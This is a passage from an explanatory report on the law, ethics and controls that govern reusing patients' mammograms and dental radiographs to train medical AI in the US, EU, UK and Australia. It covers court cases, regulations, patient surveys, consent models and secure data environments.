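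Dinerstein argued that Google could identify him by comparing those dates with location data from his phone. He also argued that the university had broken its promises of confidentiality and sold his records. In *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found some merit in the claim of a sale, because HIPAA's definition of a sale includes payment in kind and the licence appeared to count as payment. The records might also still have been legally identifiable, since exact dates rule out Safe Harbor and Dinerstein disputed whether any expert had properly assessed the risk.

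The judge still dismissed his lawsuit. HIPAA doesn't let patients sue, so he had relied mainly on contract law, and the judge found that he had not shown the financial loss that Illinois law requires. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). It held that he had no standing to sue in federal court because he had not plausibly shown a concrete or imminent injury. He did not allege that Google had identified him, and the judges doubted that sharing anonymised records could injure anyone.

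The appeals court did not decide whether the exchange was a sale. If other courts followed the trial judge's reasoning, a clinic that accepted free or discounted AI software in return for identifiable mammograms could be selling them illegally, though it could still exchange de-identified ones. A patient challenging either deal in federal court would first have to show an injury, which is difficult if she cannot find out where her image went.

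Enforcement is therefore mostly up to HHS and state attorneys general. HHS does penalise small practices for some secondary uses. In 2022 an Alabama dental practice paid $62,500 after its owner's state senate campaign used patients' contact details. That case involved named patients, but the Privacy Rule gives HHS no power over what a developer does with properly de-identified radiographs. The campaign group EPIC describes this gap in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). It was responding to an HHS request for views on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care, and urged the department to prioritise protecting patients instead.

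### Could a dental radiograph be a biometric identifier?

The 18 identifiers that Safe Harbor removes include "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", full-face photographs "and any comparable images", and any other unique characteristic. If a dental radiograph fell into one of these categories, a clinic could not use Safe Harbor to share it, because removing the identifier would mean removing the image. The clinic could not use a limited data set either, since that also excludes biometric identifiers. It would need an expert, a review board or the patient's authorisation.

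There is a serious scientific case for including dental radiographs. Heinrich and colleagues' software could identify people in a large hospital collection of panoramic radiographs. Choi, Siadari and colleagues (2024), in *Can deep learning identify humans by automatically constructing a database*, used 1,029 pairs of panoramic radiographs to develop another method of finding a person's earlier image. Packhäuser and colleagues concluded that deep learning makes chest X-rays "biometric for everyone". Standards bodies have also treated teeth as a means of identification. Aschheim and Wing (2013), in *Proposed Dental Forensic Data Supplement*, proposed adding dental records to the American standard for exchanging fingerprints and other biometric data.

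The legal case for treating these images as identifiable is weaker. HHS says in its guidance that a clinic does not have "actual knowledge" that its data is identifiable merely because it knows of studies on re-identification. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* says it is unsettled whether even a face reconstructed from a head scan is "comparable" to a photograph. *Visible Light Imaging* (2022) mentions a proposal to judge clinical photographs by whether patients could recognise themselves. Few patients would recognise their own bitewing, although software might identify them from it.

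Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent, but it excludes X-rays and mammograms used for diagnosis or treatment. Under EU law, biometric data must result from "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. A stored radiograph would not normally meet that definition, but a list of distinctive points extracted to match one patient's teeth might.

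American law probably does not treat an ordinary dental radiograph as a biometric identifier, though no ruling appears to settle the question. The argument that it should is strongest for panoramic radiographs, and HHS could settle the matter through guidance. Until then, a cautious clinic would use Expert Determination for panoramic radiographs and ask the expert to assess whether patients could be identified by matching images.

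### Pseudonymised images under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data as personal if someone can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and it has no list of identifiers to remove. It gives health data extra protection. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice clarified how the identifiability test applies to pseudonymised data.

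In this case, the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had asked a bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte. The Court ruled that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. But the board could identify the writers, so its duty to tell them who would receive their data did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.

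The same reasoning would apply to a clinic that sends out mammograms under coded numbers and keeps the key. The images remain personal data for the clinic, which must tell patients that a developer will receive them. They may not be personal data for the developer, depending on what other data it holds, such as named radiographs from insurers. If they are not, the GDPR would not apply to the developer's training.

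In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient did. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that this went beyond the Court's ruling and would weaken protection. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 changed the AI Act but not the GDPR, so the existing definition and the Court's ruling still apply.

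A trained model may contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, and the evidence that models memorise some patients' records is relevant.

### Grounds, notice and objection under the GDPR

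If the images are personal data for the developer too, the GDPR treats it as either a controller, which decides how to use them, or a processor, which only follows a controller's instructions. A developer that reads a mammogram for a hospital is usually a processor. When it uses the images to train its own product, it becomes a controller because it chooses the purpose, so it needs its own legal ground.

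*AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) points out that consent is only one of several legal grounds for using patient data. Without consent, a developer needs both a general ground, such as a legitimate interest, and a separate exception to the ban on using health data. The most relevant exception is for scientific research, which can include privately funded work. This exception must have a basis in EU or national law, so what is allowed varies between countries. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals reuse their own patients' data for research without consent, but generally forbids them from passing identifiable data to others. A German hospital may therefore find it easier to train a model itself than to give a developer the images.

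The clinic collected the images directly from patients, so it must normally tell them about the new purpose before the work begins. The developer receives the images indirectly and need not inform patients individually if this would take disproportionate effort. Patients can usually object to research, but it can continue if it is necessary for a task in the public interest, and national law may further limit the right to object.

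In September 2024 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Cegedim Santé €800,000 for treating coded patient records as anonymous. The company had collected the records from doctors who used its software and supplied them to customers for studies. The records had no names, but a code linked each patient's entries over time, and the CNIL found that someone could use the combined details to identify patients. The company should have obtained authorisation or followed the CNIL's standard rules for health data. Collections of repeated mammograms need the same kind of link between a patient's records, so managers who call these collections anonymous face a similar risk.

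### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, will give developers a more uniform way to obtain patient images without needing the patient's consent. Most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029. A developer will then be able to apply to a national health data access body for a permit. If the body approves, the clinic must supply the images unless an exemption applies, such as the one for very small businesses.

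The access body must check that the purpose is allowed and that the developer needs the data it requests. It should supply anonymised data unless the developer can show that the purpose requires pseudonymised data. Linking a mammogram to a later cancer, for example, might require it. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once. The developer must work inside a secure data environment and can take out only non-personal results. A trained model might not automatically count as non-personal, because it could retain traces of individual patients' data, so the access body may have to test it for memorisation before release.

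Besides its limits on insurance, the regulation bans using the data for advertising, for decisions that harm individuals, and for developing harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. Users who try to identify patients or remove personal data from the secure environment can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their minds later. An opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards, so a woman's mammogram stays in any project already approved. Countries may override opt-outs for certain important public purposes under strict conditions, but an ordinary commercial product would be unlikely to qualify.

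The dates are easy to confuse with those in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits and opt-outs for most health data, including images in patients' records |
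| 26 March 2031 | Permits for further kinds of data, such as genetic data; separately, rules on exchanging images for patients' own care |

### How the AI Act encourages reuse

The AI Act treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is the case for most diagnostic software. The Act's duties for high-risk devices apply to breast and dental AI tools from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Products already on sale by that date come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly.

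From then on, developers' training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the product is meant to be used. The data must also reflect the geographical setting where it will be used, as far as the product's purpose requires. A company that trained its software on American mammograms may therefore want Danish or Polish ones before selling in Denmark or Poland. Past images from local clinics are the obvious source, since collecting enough new ones could take years.

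*Global healthcare fairness* (2022) makes a similar case for sharing more data, because models trained on diverse patients tend to work better for more people. The AI Act requires developers to use suitable data, but it does not give them permission to obtain patients' images. The GDPR and national laws determine whether they can lawfully have them. One provision of the AI Act allows the use of sensitive details such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but it is not a general permission to train on medical records.

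The AI Act's duties begin almost eight months before developers can apply for most data through the Health Data Space, so many will first have to rely on contracts and national research rules. Local images may be more necessary for testing than for training, as the Norwegian comparison of screening tools suggested.

The duties may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Medical device law could impose similar duties instead.

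### Confidentiality in the United Kingdom

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. English law also has a separate common-law duty of confidentiality, so a clinic that wants to share identifiable images has to satisfy both. If the images are truly anonymous, neither normally prevents sharing them. In *Source Informatics* (1999), the Court of Appeal ruled that pharmacists did not breach confidentiality by selling anonymised prescription data without patients' consent.

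Data protection law provides grounds for using identifiable images in research and public health. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirmed that scientific research can be commercial and privately funded. Its main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The duty of confidentiality still applies, and it requires explicit consent or special legal approval. NHS England considers it likely to be impractical to get consent from the number of patients needed to develop AI.

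The usual alternative to the patient's permission is "section 251 support" under the National Health Service Act 2006. The clinic or researchers apply to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which weighs the public interest, the need for each piece of information and the likely benefit to care. The group advises, and for research the Health Research Authority makes the decision. Support lifts the duty of confidentiality for that project, but the applicants must still comply with data protection law and need further approval to use the images for anything else later.

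NHS England advises health organisations to be the controller, or a joint controller, in agreements with technology companies. The health organisations must assess the privacy risks before sharing data for AI, and tell people about a new use before it begins, for example on a website or in a waiting room. An old collection will include patients who have since died. British data protection law no longer covers them, but the duty of confidentiality does. HIPAA protects a patient's information for 50 years after death.

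In England, patients can use the National Data Opt-out to stop their confidential information from being used for research and planning. The opt-out normally applies even when a project has section 251 support, although exceptions are possible. It does not cover anonymised data, so a developer's training set may still include the mammogram of a woman who has opted out, once the clinic has removed enough identifying detail. It also generally does not cover private dental care, because it applies to care that the NHS or another public body funds or arranges.

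The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. In 2017 the UK Information Commissioner's Office found that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected this use. The trust had to promise improvements but was not fined. A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because he could not show that every member of such a varied group had a viable case. As in *Dinerstein*, the patients got no compensation, though here a regulator had found the sharing unlawful.

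### Secondary purposes in Australia

Australia's Privacy Act does not restrict the sharing of images from which no patient is "reasonably identifiable", so I-MED did not need consent. *Patient Data and Training AI* (Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics, 2025) lists three of the Act's principles that would otherwise have been relevant, covering openness about how an organisation manages data, notice to patients, and use or disclosure.

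Australian Privacy Principle 6 allows a clinic to use or disclose patient information for the purpose for which it was collected. The clinic needs consent for any other purpose unless an exception applies. One exception covers uses that patients would reasonably expect, but for health information the new purpose must also be "directly related" to the original one. Checking the quality of the clinic's own X-rays would probably qualify, but training a company's product is much harder to justify under this exception.

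Another exception permits research relevant to public health or safety if asking for consent is impracticable and the project follows approved guidelines, which require review by an ethics committee. This could cover a study of whether AI finds more cancers, but it is less clear that it would cover a private product whose results the company never publishes. Patients have no general right to object to a use that the Act allows.

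Consumer law may add some protection. *De-identified data and AI*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Corrs, warns that a clause requiring customers to let their data be used for AI training as a condition of service could be an unfair contract term. A dental practice that refused to treat patients who would not sign such a clause might therefore be at risk, even if it de-identified the radiographs.

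The most important recent reform, in force since June 2025, lets Australians sue for a serious invasion of privacy, including the misuse of personal information, without proving that it caused them a loss, an option Dinerstein lacked. They must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless and that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the court weighs any competing public interest. A patient could try suing a clinic that knowingly gave away identifiable mammograms, but would probably struggle if the clinic had carefully de-identified them.

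Penalties have also become a more realistic prospect, at least for poor security. In October 2025 a court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach that affected more than 223,000 people. This was the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act. The regulator has not brought a comparable case over the use of medical images to train AI.

The government has also proposed extending the Privacy Act from information "about" a person to information that "relates to" a person, and has agreed to consult on making malicious re-identification a crime. The wider definition alone would probably not have changed the outcome for I-MED, because the person would still have to be reasonably identifiable. A new offence could deter people from matching de-identified scans to patients, but clinics would still not need patients' permission to share the scans.

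## Consent, patients' views and the ethics of reuse

Clinics can often legally share patients' images without asking them, but patients may still expect to be asked. Most surveys tell us little about this, because researchers usually ask whether people would accept AI reading their own images, which is primary use. When researchers have asked about reuse by companies, the answers have generally been less favourable.

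### Accepting AI as a reader

Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, surveyed women who came for screening at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas between February and August 2023. Of 3,495 patients, 518 filled in the 29-question form. Seventy-one per cent wanted AI as a second reader alongside a radiologist, and 4.4 per cent were comfortable with AI reading alone. About 74 per cent thought the clinic should get their consent before using AI on their mammogram. On data privacy, 35.5 per cent were very or extremely concerned and 29.5 per cent were moderately concerned. Some of these women may have been worried about companies keeping their images, but the published results do not separate that concern from others.

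Only 15 per cent of patients took part. They resembled the clinic's other patients in age and ethnicity, but may have held stronger opinions about AI. *Opinions and Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Care Delivery* (Dontchos, Dodelzon and colleagues, 2025) reports a 70 per cent response rate among breast imaging patients at eight US practices. Between 43 and 51 per cent of the 3,532 respondents were undecided on general questions about AI in healthcare.

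The Dallas team later added patients from Parkland Health, a public safety-net system for people without insurance. The ASCO Post's *Most Patients Support Use of AI in Mammogram Readings, Survey Reveals* reports 406 patients from Parkland and 518 from the academic hospital. The academic group matches the earlier survey in size and dates, so the two studies are not independent. HealthDay's *Most Women Support AI Assistance in Mammogram Interpretation* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of all 924 patients accepted AI, alone or as a second reader, but UT Southwestern's *Most patients support AI to help read mammograms with doctor oversight* (2026) puts overall support at 71.5 per cent.

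Parkland's patients were more concerned about data privacy than the academic hospital's (odds ratio 1.87, confidence interval 1.22 to 2.93). If 35 in 100 patients at the academic hospital were concerned, for example, about 50 in 100 would be concerned at Parkland. Parkland's patients were also less likely to approve of AI, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and race. The difference in privacy concern may likewise reflect who attends each clinic more than the clinic itself.

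Dental patients also seem comfortable with AI reading their radiographs. In *Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, a 2022 study, patients rated the statement that AI is useful 4.2 out of 5 on average, and their fear of AI in dentistry 1.6. Coloured AI overlays helped them recognise decay on a radiograph but did not significantly change their trust in the dentist's diagnosis.

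### Accepting reuse by a company

The clearest evidence on reuse comes from the Netherlands and concerns diagnostic images in general, not mammograms or dental radiographs specifically. In *Retrospective Radiology Research*, Ongena, Kwee and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative panel in September 2022, and about 2,400 adults answered. The researchers told respondents that hospitals store images that others can reuse for research, and that nobody could identify the patients from the anonymised data, then asked who should be allowed to reuse it.

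| Who would reuse the images | Never | Only with the patient's explicit consent | Without explicit consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 2.6% | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| A university | 10.3% | 73.3% | 16.4% |
| Another non-commercial institution | 17.6% | 68.6% | 13.8% |
| A government agency | 20.5% | 63.3% | 16.2% |
| A commercial firm | 63.5% | 34.2% | 2.3% |

Most people refused to let companies use the data, even though the researchers had told them it was anonymous. Some may not have believed this, but better de-identification alone would probably not change many of these answers.

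Among the 770 respondents who spent long enough on the explanation to have read it properly, the share who would let hospitals reuse images without consent rose to 41 per cent, but 66 per cent still refused companies altogether. This is a weak test of whether people would be more willing to allow reuse if they understood the subject better, since the explanation was only 80 words long and left out why companies want images.

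For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at the Stockholm hospital that ran the ScreenTrustCAD study. The interviewer showed each woman a mammogram and asked whether it would be sensitive to share such an image with other hospitals or with companies developing algorithms. The women were happy to share information within the healthcare system but reluctant to share it with companies, and some saw sharing with companies as a great violation of their privacy. They minded less if nobody could connect the image to them. Many still wanted a say, and one woman said, "I would like to know beforehand".

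An Australian experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 people eligible for breast screening to choose between pairs of imaginary screening programmes. The programmes differed in the AI's role, accuracy and owner, how well its data represented women, and the waiting time for results. They also differed in whether they used a woman's data only for her own care, for research and better services, or to improve the algorithm.

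Reuse made no measurable difference to people's choices. In the statistical model, each feature has a coefficient β, and if two programmes differ only in that feature, the share of people expected to choose the one that has it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

About 51 per cent would choose a programme that reuses data to improve the algorithm over one that does not (β = 0.034). Ownership mattered far more. About 70 per cent would choose a programme whose AI belonged to the Australian health department over one whose AI belonged to a foreign company that profits from it (β = 0.840).

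The conflict with the Dutch survey is partly due to wording. Pearce and colleagues described the data as non-identifiable and did not specify that a company would receive it. Their model also estimates each feature separately, so it cannot show whether people mind reuse more when a foreign company owns the AI.

People's answers also depend on whether they are asked to consider the benefits of reuse. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* cites a Wellcome Trust study of 246 patients and healthcare workers in which 17 per cent opposed giving companies access to their data for research. When the question mentioned possible benefits, 61 per cent said they would rather share data with companies than miss those benefits.

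Illness may also affect people's willingness to share data. *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* cites a survey of 838 German cancer patients and survivors, of whom 96.7 per cent would provide clinical data for research, about a third of them only under certain conditions. *Health data sharing in Germany* reports that only about 43 per cent of the general population would share health data with public research institutions and 29 per cent with private ones, while 66 per cent would refuse to share it with technology companies. The questions differed, but a developer who quotes only surveys of cancer patients may overestimate support among healthy women who attend screening.

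There is less evidence from dentistry. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey of several groups with an interest in dental care, 61.5 per cent of respondents would let AI access electronic patient records only with the patient's prior consent, and 27.6 per cent opposed access altogether. The question covered AI used in treatment as well as the reuse of data. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* (Mihut, Cristache and colleagues, 2026) found 30 sources on consent and dental AI, most of them conceptual, ethical or regulatory, with little data from patients.

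### Four models of consent

Mihut and colleagues distinguish consent to AI in a patient's own care from consent to reuse of the patient's data for training. UT Southwestern, for example, tells patients in its general consent wording that AI may help radiologists read images. Accepting this does not give a developer permission to keep a woman's mammogram.

Clinics can handle permission for reuse in four main ways.

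| Model | Woman screened every two years | Patient at a dental check-up |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | The programme asks her about each project, perhaps several times between screens | The practice asks whether a named developer may use today's bitewings for one product |
| Broad consent | She agrees once, at her first screen, to a described range of future uses | She agrees when she registers, and this covers later radiographs |
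| Opt-out | Each invitation explains the reuse, which goes ahead unless she objects | The practice sends her a notice, and she has to reply if she objects |
| Consent waiver | An ethics committee or other authority approves the project, and nobody asks her | The same, for stored radiographs from many practices |

Specific consent gives patients the most control but usually loses the most data. Suppose a developer needs images from nearly 67,000 women, as in the earlier testing example. In the Dutch survey, 36.5 per cent of respondents would allow companies to reuse images, with or without consent. If only that share agreed when asked, the programme would have to approach about 183,000 women. The real number could be higher, because people who want to be asked may still say no.

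How a clinic asks for consent also matters. The two American surveys had response rates of 15 and 70 per cent, and response rates to consent requests might vary just as widely. Getting consent for old images would mean tracing each woman, and Ongena and colleagues note that some patients will be seriously ill or dead by then. In breast screening, these include women with the most dangerous cancers, so a tool tested only on women who could reply might miss such cancers more often than its test results suggest.

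Broad consent, which patients give once, requires fewer decisions than consent for each study and is more popular. *Patient consent preferences on sharing personal health information during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes an earlier survey of 222 patients at a Canadian cancer clinic. Fifty-six per cent preferred broad consent, 38 per cent wanted to decide on each study, and 6 per cent would not share their data at all. About half were uncomfortable sharing with companies, so a broad consent form that covers both universities and companies may lose people who would have agreed to share with universities alone.

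Broad consent is weak because the purposes for which data are used can change after patients agree. A woman who had agreed to research on X-ray equipment when OPTIMAM began would not have expected her mammograms to train commercial AI. A screening programme can deal with this by asking for consent again at each visit. That is harder in dentistry because when patients change practices, their radiographs and consent records may stay at the old one.

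Any consent model that relies on patients' agreement can also make the data less representative. Ozcan and colleagues found that the odds of being concerned about privacy were 2.87 times as high for non-Hispanic Black women as for non-Hispanic White women. If a group made up 10 per cent of patients, and 20 per cent of its members agreed to reuse compared with 40 per cent of other patients, the group would supply only about 5 per cent of the images. Black women in the Dallas survey were also more worried about biased AI, and a consent rule that left them out of the data could make that bias more likely.

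An opt-out excludes only the images of people who object and act on it. The data are therefore more complete, partly because they include people who would have refused if asked. Only 2.3 per cent of the Dutch respondents thought companies should be able to reuse images without explicit consent. An opt-out for commercial use would go against the stated view of nearly everyone else, and people can object only if they know about it. A leaflet with every screening invitation gives women a fair chance to find out, but a poster in a dentist's waiting room is easier to miss. Legal opt-outs also often do not cover de-identified images or private dental care.

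With a consent waiver, a study can keep nearly all the images, including those of patients who have died. The collection is still not fully representative, because it lacks women who never attend screening and people who cannot afford a dentist. Waivers are easiest to defend for studies like EDITH, where a public body has reviewed the purpose and the results will inform a national programme. They are much harder to defend for commercial training. A company that wants images of future patients could reasonably have the clinic ask for broad consent, which would take one question at a screening visit or dental registration.

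### The argument that images should serve future patients

The best-known argument against requiring individual consent comes from the framework by the radiologist David Larson and his Stanford colleagues, which appears in Larson, Magnus and colleagues (2020), *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence*. The argument runs as follows:

1. A clinic takes an image to care for the patient, and that purpose is fulfilled once it has provided the care.
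2. Everyone who takes part in the healthcare system, including patients, has a moral obligation to help improve it.
3. Clinics should therefore treat the data as a form of public good and use it to benefit future patients.
4. Neither patients nor clinics should have full rights to control the data or profit from it, as Ridley, in *New framework could support ethical data sharing for AI*, puts it.

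According to Clinical Research News' *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (2020), Larson prefers "wide" release of images under the framework to putting them on a public website, so that only people who identify themselves and accept responsibility can use the data. The clinic's ethical obligations then extend to everyone who handles it.

The first step proves little by itself. A letter has served its purpose once the recipient has read it, but that does not entitle anyone else to publish it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the obligation in the second step, which Larson and colleagues take from a 2013 article by Faden and others. That obligation is one of seven listed in Healthcare Innovation's *At RSNA 2021, a Focus on the Ethics of AI in Radiology*. The others include respecting patients' rights and dignity, not imposing nonclinical risks and burdens on them, and addressing health inequalities.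 Critics can therefore base objections to the framework on some of its own obligations.

### Autonomy, unequal benefit and private gain

The objection from autonomy is that a duty to contribute data does not give others the right to take it. People may have a duty to give to charity, but a charity cannot take money from their accounts without permission. Some of the Swedish women linked consent to having a say in how their mammograms were used. They might have supported a cancer study but not a company's product.

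A defender of reuse without consent can reply that today's patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients' records, so it is unfair to accept the benefits but refuse to contribute. Asking everyone also takes time and money that could go into care. The fairness argument is strongest when the same population benefits, as in a national screening programme. It is weaker for a company that might sell its product elsewhere or never finish it. It does not justify secrecy, since a clinic can tell patients about a use even if it does not let them refuse.

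The benefits may be unequal even within one country. An uninsured woman at a safety-net clinic could supply a mammogram for a tool that her clinic cannot afford. Patients may also have to pay for AI themselves, as RadNet's patients did when they were charged $40 for its additional AI programs. If her mammogram were left out, the tool might work less well for women like her, but including it does not give her access to the tool. The duty to address health inequalities is therefore a reason both to include a wide range of patients and to make the finished product available to them.

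The hardest objection to answer is that the framework lets companies profit from patients' images. A ban on selling images does not stop a developer from selling software trained on them. If the hospital may not profit from the data and the patient has no claim to it, the company may be the only party that makes money. Developers can reply that they pay for the labelling, testing and regulatory work needed to turn an archive of X-rays into a product. That spending justifies a return on their investment, but it does not show that they should get the images for free.

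There are other proposals for sharing the gains. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a set of British recommendations from 2019, proposes a standard way of pricing patient data, with any profits going back into healthcare technology. *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* proposes a public utility that would give researchers access to lung scans while the images stay where patients received care. Either approach could work for mammograms, which large programmes already collect in a standard way. Both would be harder to apply to dental radiographs, because each practice would have to agree to take part or be required to by law.

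### The developers' case for wider access

Developers justify reusing patient data mainly by its benefit to patients, as Kheiron does for mammograms and Overjet's Wardah Inam does for stored dental radiographs. Larson makes a similar point from the hospital side, saying in HealthITAnalytics' *Privacy Protection Key for Using Patient Data to Develop AI Tools* that electronic data and new processing tools can "dramatically accelerate" the development of applications that benefit patients.

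The case for reusing patient images is strongest for safety testing, because a tool that has never been tested on images from a particular machine or patient group may fail on them without anyone noticing. Pearce and colleagues' respondents also cared about this, and were willing to wait about eight extra days for results from an AI that represented all women.

Viberg Johansson and colleagues suggest that patients may not understand why private companies need data to advance the technology. If so, developers and clinics could explain why, and none of the benefits that Kheiron or Overjet describes depends on patients being uninformed.

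### Trust and attendance

Critics of undisclosed sharing often warn that it could make patients lose trust and stop attending. If 1,000 women stayed away from a breast screening programme that finds 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would miss about five cancers it would otherwise have found. Even a small fall in attendance could offset some of the benefit of a better tool.

Pearce and colleagues tried to estimate such effects from their imaginary programmes. Among the 531 respondents who had attended screening before, they predicted 18.1 per cent higher uptake with a locally developed AI that represented all women than with an international one that represented most. Using AI at its current accuracy, instead of waiting until it outperformed every radiologist, lowered predicted uptake by 21.9 per cent. These figures probably overstate what would happen, because people can reject an imaginary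 programme without risking their health. Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of real trials of AI in screening. Nothing in their experiment suggests that disclosed reuse of non-identifiable data would reduce attendance.

The Swedish women said AI would not make them leave the screening programme. They already attended screening and trusted the healthcare system, and only 16 of the 63 women invited took part, so the study may have missed women with less trust. In RSNA's *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography*, one of the Dallas researchers warns that scepticism about AI "could impact screening adherence", but the Dallas survey did not measure attendance.

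All this evidence concerns what people say they would do about AI or about reuse that somebody has explained to them. People might react more strongly if they found out afterwards that a clinic had shared their images in secret. Researchers could test this by comparing bookings at I-MED's clinics before and after the news broke in September 2024 with bookings at competing clinics over the same period. Dental researchers would need to count patients who switch practices as well as those who stop going, since a patient who distrusts one dentist can usually find another, while a woman who distrusts a national screening programme may have no free alternative.

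The evidence that undisclosed sharing lowers attendance is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that patients want to know about sharing. Most Dutch respondents wanted explicit consent even for reuse by the hospital that took the image.

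## Controls on access, contracts and training

Asking patients for permission is one way to control how developers use their images. Hospitals can also keep the images on computers they control, put a platform between themselves and the developer, write limits into a contract, or train a shared model without pooling the images. No single arrangement suits every use, because reading new mammograms has different requirements from training a tool on old ones.

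### Secure data environments and the Five Safes

In a secure data environment, the developer works with the images inside the environment instead of receiving a copy. This makes it much harder for the developer to keep the images, pass them on or compare them with others it holds. As the I-MED case suggested, such restrictions may protect patients at least as much as removing identifying details from the files.

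British organisations commonly judge these environments by the Five Safes, a set of questions that originated at the Office for National Statistics.

| Test | Question | Example for mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will the users follow the rules? | Each user has training and a personal account |
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The study could improve screening |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent copying? | Users cannot download the images |
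| Safe data | How much do the records reveal? | Staff have removed names and exact birth dates |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Only totals for large groups leave the system |

Strong controls in one area can offset weak controls in another. For example, a hospital can leave exact intervals between mammograms in the data if users cannot take the records away.

### One developer's application

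The Grampian Data Safe Haven (DaSH) in Aberdeen controls access to the mammograms listed in *Scottish Breast Screening Service (SBSS) mammography dataset (2016–2019)*, by de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues. *Introducing a new Trusted Research Environment*, by Wilde, Anderson and colleagues (2022), explains that safe havens in Scotland had mostly handled tables of data, so DaSH and its partners built a platform for images. The first project to use it tested Kheiron's breast screening tool, Mia.

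The steps below combine the platform's design, from the University of Aberdeen's *Creating a Safe Haven for Image Data*, with DaSH's current rules. The rules come from SATRE's *Grampian Data Safe Haven (DaSH)* (2026), DaSH's self-assessment against a British standard for secure environments.

1. **Project.** The developer meets DaSH staff and submits a project document and study protocol. The university's data protection officers decide whether the project needs a full privacy assessment or a data-sharing agreement. The organisation responsible for the data must agree to the access, and the developer must agree to pay the costs.
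2. **People.** DaSH checks each user's identity, records their training and gives them an account that nobody else may use.
3. **Data.** Staff de-identify the records by a method called "hidden in plain sight". They swap names and postcodes and slightly change birth dates. If a real name slips through, a reader cannot easily tell it from the false ones around it.
4. **Settings.** The developer uploads a virtual machine, a self-contained computer in software form, with its AI tool inside. The tool then reads the mammograms within the safe haven.
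5. **Outputs.** One or two research coordinators check everything the developer asks to take out. They do not release counts below five or any data about individual patients.

A results table could therefore show how many of 10,000 women the tool recalled, but not that three of them had a rare tumour. The University of Aberdeen says Kheiron's project covered 220,000 mammograms from more than 55,000 people. According to the University of Glasgow, the project showed that Mia's performance depended on the X-ray equipment and its software, and that Mia needed tuning to local conditions. Kheiron and the NHS could learn this from totals, without anyone taking a mammogram away.

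Training a new model is harder to control because the developer would want to take the model out at the end, and nobody can read millions of parameters to see whether they reveal a patient's data. The standard requires a written policy for outputs that staff cannot check by hand. DaSH scored itself 1 out of 2 on this point and promises clearer guidance. It also does not require researchers to state their likely outputs at the start, so a disagreement over exporting a model might arise only after the developer has paid to train it. The safe haven could refuse to release models, or release them only after testing how much they have memorised about each patient.

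A data safe haven cannot stop a user from photographing the screen, and its protection ends when the AI tool is moved elsewhere. For the later evaluation of Mia in Aberdeen's screening service, NHS Grampian told patients that Kheiron's data centre was in Dublin and that Amazon supplied the cloud computing. The evaluation relied on a contract to control what happened to images outside the safe haven.

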